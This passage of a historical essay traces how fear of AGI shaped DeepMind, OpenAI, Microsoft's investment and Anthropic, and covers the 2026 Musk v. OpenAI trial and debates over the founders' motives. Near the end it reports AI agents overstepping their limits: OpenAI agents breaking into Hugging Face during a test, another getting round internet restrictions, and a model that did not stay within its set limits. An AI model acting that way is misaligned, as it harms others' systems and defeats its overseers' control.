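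His examples were commercial. Google's search engine had jumped 10 percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures of question-answering, and the auto-complete in Gmail was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood and said it explained why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Most of the four pages are blacked out, so Scott may have mentioned other dangers, but the visible text doesn't mention extinction or losing control of machines.

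In a confidential memo to Microsoft's board that June, Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer whose experiments were large enough for Microsoft to learn from them what kind of computers to build. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself.

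Scott testified on 13 May 2026 that both Microsoft and OpenAI had been behind Google. He was a witness for the defence, and Microsoft had good reason to describe the deal as ordinary competition, since Musk accused it of helping to betray a charity. But Scott's 2019 email came from a different case, and he wrote it long before Musk sued. Microsoft paid for OpenAI's next supercomputer because it feared that Google would have a better search engine, whereas OpenAI's founders had feared that Google would build AGI first and misuse it.

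When Microsoft and OpenAI announced their deal, Altman called the creation of AGI "the most important technological development in human history". In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

### Anthropic's founders leave

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. OpenAI announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". The group included Jack Clark and Amodei's sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy. All three had signed the GPT-2 announcement, and others in the group had worked on GPT-3.

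Anthropic announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million in funding from a round led by Jaan Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had once wanted to decide how OpenAI used its technology, and Eric Schmidt, who in 2016 had compared fears of runaway AI to a film. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the beginning, so its directors could weigh the public interest against profit, but it had no nonprofit parent and no cap on returns.

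Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group had believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought that AI models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, and that making models larger would not by itself give them good values. Two of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led the research behind the first belief. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they and their colleagues found that a language model's error fell smoothly as the model grew:

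L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Here L is the model's error, measured as the average of −log p (the quantity inside the perplexity formula), and N is the number of parameters. With enough data and training, a model ten times larger has an error about 16% lower. The researchers saw no sign of the trend ending, so anyone with enough money had a fairly predictable way to build better models.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common assumption that the group had left because of Microsoft. He also denied having objected to commercial products as such. He said there had been real disagreements about how to handle both, but that it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The dates partly support his account, since he stayed for almost a year and a half after the Microsoft deal and helped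 build GPT-3 with the computers it paid for.

His account is polite about Altman, and he gave it while the two ran competing companies. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which relies on many former OpenAI employees, puts more weight on the group's distrust of Altman and on disputes about how quickly to release GPT-3. These explanations are compatible, because someone who thinks a company is taking risks will care more about whether he can trust the person in charge.

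### The counterweight argument again

In 2015 Altman had argued that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it had better be somebody other than Google. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way. In a 2026 document written to guide its Claude models, it called its work "a calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier. Its founders had to assume, as OpenAI's had, that nobody could stop AI and that their group would stay careful under pressure.

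Anthropic added a claim about research that was missing from Altman's email. It argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in the largest models, so people who wanted to solve them needed such models to study. On this argument, a safety lab at the frontier is useful even if it never wins the race to AGI. The argument also depends much less on a hard takeoff, because the lab's methods can help competitors for as long as development continues. But it doesn't show that the lab has to sell what it builds or train the largest model in the world. A group with access to other companies' models could do much of the same work, though those companies could withdraw the access.

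Amodei also hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a careful lab's practices so as not to look worse. OpenAI's founders had mostly hoped to beat or restrain a rival. Some evidence supports Amodei's view. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. But the companies wrote these policies themselves and could rewrite them. Competitors will also copy an easy precaution much more readily than one that would make them lose their lead.

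The race model gives a rough idea of how much good Anthropic's example would have to do. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's entry, adding a third team raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. To cancel this increase, Anthropic would have to reduce how much all three teams mind losing by about a quarter. A lab founded by people who had fallen out with OpenAI was unlikely to have that effect on it. However, Anthropic's case relies on shared research and pressure from customers or governments, which the model leaves out.

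Anthropic's founders had also seen how OpenAI's need for computing power affected its independence, and their own company soon had the same need. In early 2023 Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power.

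## 2023–2026: The record in court and the dispute over what the fear was for

By early 2023 Microsoft was paying for OpenAI's computers and Google for some of Anthropic's. Elon Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, owned no part of either lab, and that year he founded a competitor, xAI. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a longer one in federal court in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, he claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his support for an altruistic research project to later get rich from an ordinary company. OpenAI said he was suing to help xAI.

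Each side published emails that embarrassed the other, which made the case useful to historians long before a jury heard it. OpenAI posted the first few in March 2024, five days after Musk sued. His lawyers quoted many more in an amended complaint that November, and OpenAI replied in December with its own timeline. At this stage the public saw only what one side or the other had chosen to release. Brockman's diary and Shivon Zilis's messages are more revealing because they came from files that people had to hand over before the trial.

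Musk's main claim depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money for a particular public purpose and could not use it for another. This legal question had little to do with AI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation that October, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object.

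Musk dropped his accusation of fraud on the Friday before the trial. Fortune (2026) reports that this left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint: breach of a charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and award charity a sum that Fortune (2026) puts at $150 billion. His damages expert had attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions.

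### Russell's testimony

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers had hired Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had warned about AI alongside Stephen Hawking in 2014. He offered four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without more work on understanding and controlling it, that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway, and that the risks could become catastrophic. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three and excluded the last in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction without adopting them. The judge ruled that an expert can't simply pass on what others say, and that such numbers might unfairly influence the jury.

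The ruling was about evidence, but it identified a real weakness. Shane Legg answered a similar question in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and there is still no accepted way to calculate the figure.

According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press report, Russell charged $5,000 an hour. He told the jury that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and would keep pulling further ahead. He said the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

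Russell's testimony helped Musk less than it seemed to. If the first company to reach AGI gains a huge and growing advantage, OpenAI had a stronger reason to raise billions of dollars quickly. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. Russell had also given no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. The judge let him testify regardless, but eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* notes that Musk's lawyers still had to connect the dangers he described to specific decisions by OpenAI.

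Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk still told the jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. With the jury out of the room, the judge called it "ironic" that he was building an AI company despite these risks. She had already rejected most of his request to keep xAI out of the trial, because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue.

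OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also questioned Musk's record as a campaigner for safety. Musk has long said he met President Obama to warn him about AI. According to Axios, Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Historians should also look for corroboration of other stories that come only from Musk.

The judge's limits were sensible, since nine jurors could not have settled in three weeks what researchers had disputed for decades. But the limits also kept some evidence about OpenAI's behaviour from the jury, including posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. The posts appear to be by Jan Leike, who had helped run the company's research on controlling superintelligence and wrote that day that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The judge excluded the posts because Musk had no permissible use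 for them.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was the first question on the verdict form. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that once the jurors had answered yes, they had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken a trust or enriched itself unfairly.

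The harm alleged in each claim had to come after a cut-off date, the earliest in August 2021 and the latest a year later, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured it.

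The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", DW reports. She also suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the question of when Musk should have sued was one of fact, and higher courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore challenge the judge's decision.

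Musk called the result a matter of timing and promised to appeal, but he seems to have been unable to start. A party usually has to wait until the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still open. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. When Mondaq's commentary appeared, some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. xAI did appeal in July, but in a separate trade-secret case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

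In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else without a final judgment, MLex (2026) reports. Musk and xAI complain in the California case that OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding competitors, although Musk's own expert described competition in the industry as a threat to humanity. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI should reach a jury in Texas on 15 March 2027.

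No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders owed Musk or the public a nonprofit, or whether they broke that obligation. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that anyone would ever get an answer. But the trial produced a large public record of what the founders wrote and later said under oath, which people have used to support very different accounts of why the founders were afraid.

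### Sincere fear and an unwanted race

On the most generous account, the founders meant what they said and none of them wanted a race. They feared AGI, distrusted whoever was ahead, and started new labs to make things safer, but each new lab gave the others a reason to hurry.

There is good evidence for this. Legg described the danger in public before he had a company, and DeepMind's founders accepted less money from Google than Facebook had offered. A PC Gamer article about Russell's part in the trial quotes an account of someone at Google DeepMind worrying "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". The remark is second-hand, but people at the company that supposedly led the race would have had little reason to invent such a fear.

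Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had served on a nonprofit board that was meant to resist that pressure and had failed to do so. They were also defending their decision to dismiss him, which many people thought they had handled badly.

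Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, made the best case against this account, although she shares the fear. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously examining the idea. They compared AI to an arms race, in which a country that stops is at the mercy of one that doesn't. Grace answered that if the machine is likely to kill everyone, including whoever builds it, winning is not worth much, and even a selfish competitor has reason to stop. She also listed technologies, such as human cloning, that people had held back despite their possible benefits.

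Grace's argument works best against someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. A founder who puts the risk at 5% and expects a rival to become a dictator can still prefer to race. But the founders, who may not have wanted a race, did little to find out whether they could avoid one. In 2015 Altman dismissed the possibility of stopping AI ("almost definitely not") and then proposed to hire many of the people whose agreement would have been needed.

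### Fear as a sales pitch

Other critics think the fear was useful, whether or not anyone felt it. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gave this a popular name, "criti-hype", in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but predicts harm instead of benefit. Vinsel was mainly writing about academics and journalists, who gain attention by criticising powers that a technology doesn't have. The idea fits company founders even better, because when they warn that their product might end the world, they are also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful.

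Karen Hao makes a related argument in *Empire of AI*. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour, claimed to civilise the people they ruled, and said they had to be strong to defeat a wicked rival. In her view, people who expect utopia from AGI and people who expect doom both help the companies, because both believe that AGI is coming and matters more than anything else. That belief would justify taking other people's data and building enormous data centres.

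The founders provided some of the best evidence for this view. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and DeepMind's leaders used public fear of AI when they asked Alphabet for $15 billion and independence. Hao also suggests that Altman echoed Musk's language while courting him. This is plausible, but Altman had published his warning on his blog three months before he proposed the lab.

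The weakness of this explanation is that fear brought in much less money than ordinary business did. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $30 million from 2017. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first round. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion mainly to catch up with Google, and Kevin Scott testified that most of his Microsoft colleagues had been "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

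Hao's own reporting also contains evidence that the fear was sincere. She writes that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI researchers that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. Some of them thought he meant it literally, and because he was talking to colleagues rather than investors, it is hard to see how the remark could have been a sales pitch.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licences. Two weeks later he, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the statement on extinction. Critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Start-ups and volunteer groups often can't afford the lawyers and inspections that a big company can.

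Marc Andreessen made the charge in June in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's observation about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists campaigned for the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it let them profit from selling illegal drink. Andreessen cast the chief executives calling for regulation as bootleggers. In October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open AI models.

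Both men had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which licensing might have hurt, and Ng also ran a fund that started AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit an explanation based on big companies' profits. Hinton's reply shows that some of the Baptists were sincere, but it is little evidence either way about the chief executives.

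SB 1047, a California bill, tested the charge in 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although the leading companies should have welcomed it if they wanted burdensome rules that spared their weaker competitors. Meta and others feared that it would discourage open models. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, whose company would have had to obey it, said California should probably pass it. Andreessen's firm and Ng fought it, and the governor vetoed it that September.

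The simple accusation therefore failed, but a subtler one survived, which was that companies talk about future superintelligence to keep rules away from the products they already sell. In June 2023, weeks after Altman had asked the Senate for licences, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Someone could sincerely want rules for dangerous systems and think that today's systems are not dangerous. But OpenAI's systems had become far more capable over those two years, so by Altman's original reasoning the case for licences should have become stronger.

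### The duty to build AGI

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres explain the fear of AI catastrophe and the race to build AGI through the ideas behind them. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, and Torres once belonged to the movement the two now attack. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these schools promise a utopia of enhanced or digital people, and that believers came to see AGI as the way to reach it. In their account, extinction frightens believers so much partly because it would prevent that utopia. Gebru and Torres trace the schools back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also wanted to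 perfect humanity.

Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated use under stated conditions. Gebru and Torres also argue that a machine meant to do everything has no stated use or conditions to test it for, so nobody can show that it is safe. They want researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead.

The personal connections are their best evidence. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates, many of whom were effective altruists.

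James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had argued in 2023 that the acronym turns people who disagree about politics, religion and AI into a single conspiracy and leaves out left-wing transhumanism. Several of the most important people in this history also fit the bundle poorly. Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, and Microsoft's executives could want a better search engine without believing in a theory of utopia. Some of the ideas have origins linked to eugenics, but the arguments about AGI could still be right or wrong.

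The ideology also gives surprisingly little reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered how much good is lost if people are slow to settle the galaxies. Suppose the universe stays usable for a billion years. A delay of T years then wastes a fraction T/10⁹ of all the good that people could ever do. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, it saves roughly that fraction of the expected total, so waiting is worthwhile when

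Δp > T / 10⁹

A ten-year pause would be worth it if it reduced the risk by more than one in a hundred million. Someone who accepts this reasoning should be extremely patient, and needs another premise to justify speed, perhaps that less careful people will build AGI first. Bostrom also pointed out that speed matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because they might otherwise die before the technology can help them. The ideology explains why AGI seemed so important to the founders, but not why they raced to build it.

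### Words, sacrifices and hard choices

In 2015 and 2016, OpenAI's founders expressed more fear in their private emails than in its launch announcement, which didn't mention extinction or Google. If the fear had been only a sales pitch, they should have sounded less afraid in private. Neither side in the lawsuit seems to have produced a message in which a founder admitted to making up the danger, though both had good reason to look for one. The founders did tell each other things they didn't say publicly, including that openness was partly for recruitment and that the billion dollars was partly for show. They seem to have been honest about their fear but less honest about their plans. However, an email to a billionaire donor is also a sales pitch, so the agreement between their private and public words is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks.

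A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity. Some of OpenAI's first researchers gave up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Most of the founders, by contrast, took a risk that made them very rich, and Brockman's stake came to almost $30 billion. Nobody knew in 2015 that this would happen, so their wealth doesn't make them insincere, but their later careers show little about what they would have given up.

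The most informative cases are those in which fear and self-interest would lead a founder to do different things. These are rare because the counterweight argument turns the fear of AGI into a reason to build it, so a founder who believes the argument can nearly always do what benefits him and say that he did it for safety. Musk is the clearest example. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering X.AI in Nevada, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He could say that he would have preferred a pause, and that without one the world needed a lab he trusted. His actions are also consistent with wanting his competitors to stop while he caught up.

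Anthropic did better in one such case. According to a 2024 profile in TIME, it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the most famous AI company in the world. By waiting, Anthropic almost certainly gave up a great deal of money and attention, although it could not have known how much at the time.

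The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and a report by Axios, OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After another agent got round its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions slowed the companies in a close race, so safety concerns could plainly change what they did. But any company whose product had broken into someone else's computers would have had lawyers, customers and officials to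 satisfy, just as carmakers recall faulty cars for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction. The pauses were also short or open-ended, and no company stopped for good. In February, Semafor reported, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of real caution, since OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had used the model.

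### Did fear cause the race?

Worried investors helped pay for DeepMind, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, Musk paid for OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders founded Anthropic. This sequence does not prove that there would have been no race without the fear, because something else could have been driving these events.

The obvious candidate here is money. The 2012 auction for Hinton and his students had already shown how much search companies would pay for neural networks. The amount of computation used to train notable AI systems also began growing faster years before OpenAI existed. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that it doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

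Sevilla and colleagues found a second change. In late 2015 a few systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, began to use 10 to 100 times more computation than was typical. DeepMind had Google's chips by then, but it also had the unusual aim of building AGI. A company that wanted a better search engine had no obvious reason to spend that much on a board game. Fear of AGI and belief in it may therefore have affected the size of the boldest experiments more than the growth of the whole field.

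The effect of fear varied a good deal along the chain:

| Step | What fear contributed | Likely course without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Some of the first money and much of Legg's motive | Its founders still want AGI, but struggle to find investors |
| Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | The safety terms | Google buys it anyway, or hires its researchers |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Musk's money and the main reason for founding it | Most of its researchers work at Google, Facebook or universities |
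| Microsoft's investment, 2019 | Very little | Microsoft spends heavily to catch up with Google, alone or with another partner |
| Anthropic, 2021 | The founders' reasons for leaving and their first investors | They build similar models at OpenAI or Google |

Fear mattered most when the investments were small and ordinary investors were doubtful. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told the Associated Press that uncertainty about AI had made OpenAI a risky investment in its early years, whereas investors now put money into "something we know works". People who believed that humanity's future was at stake were willing to pay before anyone knew that AI worked. By the time the investments reached billions of dollars, Microsoft and Google had their own reasons to make them.

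Without OpenAI, large language models would probably have arrived later, though nobody can say how much later. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind them, in 2017 while trying to improve translation, and Google published BERT the following year. But OpenAI was the first to build a language model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Other companies took about a year to announce models of that size, and might have taken longer without OpenAI's published results to guide them. However, Dario Amodei and Sutskever had both worked at Google, and might have done the same research there with more computers.

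Chatbots, too, would have reached the public without the fear of AGI. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 because it would not release the chatbot he had helped build. He co-founded Character.AI out of frustration with Google's caution, not fear of AGI, and the company opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

Fear was arguably more responsible for the speed of what followed. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had kept that chatbot, Claude, private partly to avoid setting off a race, but the rumours about it helped to start one. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google Brain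 to compete.
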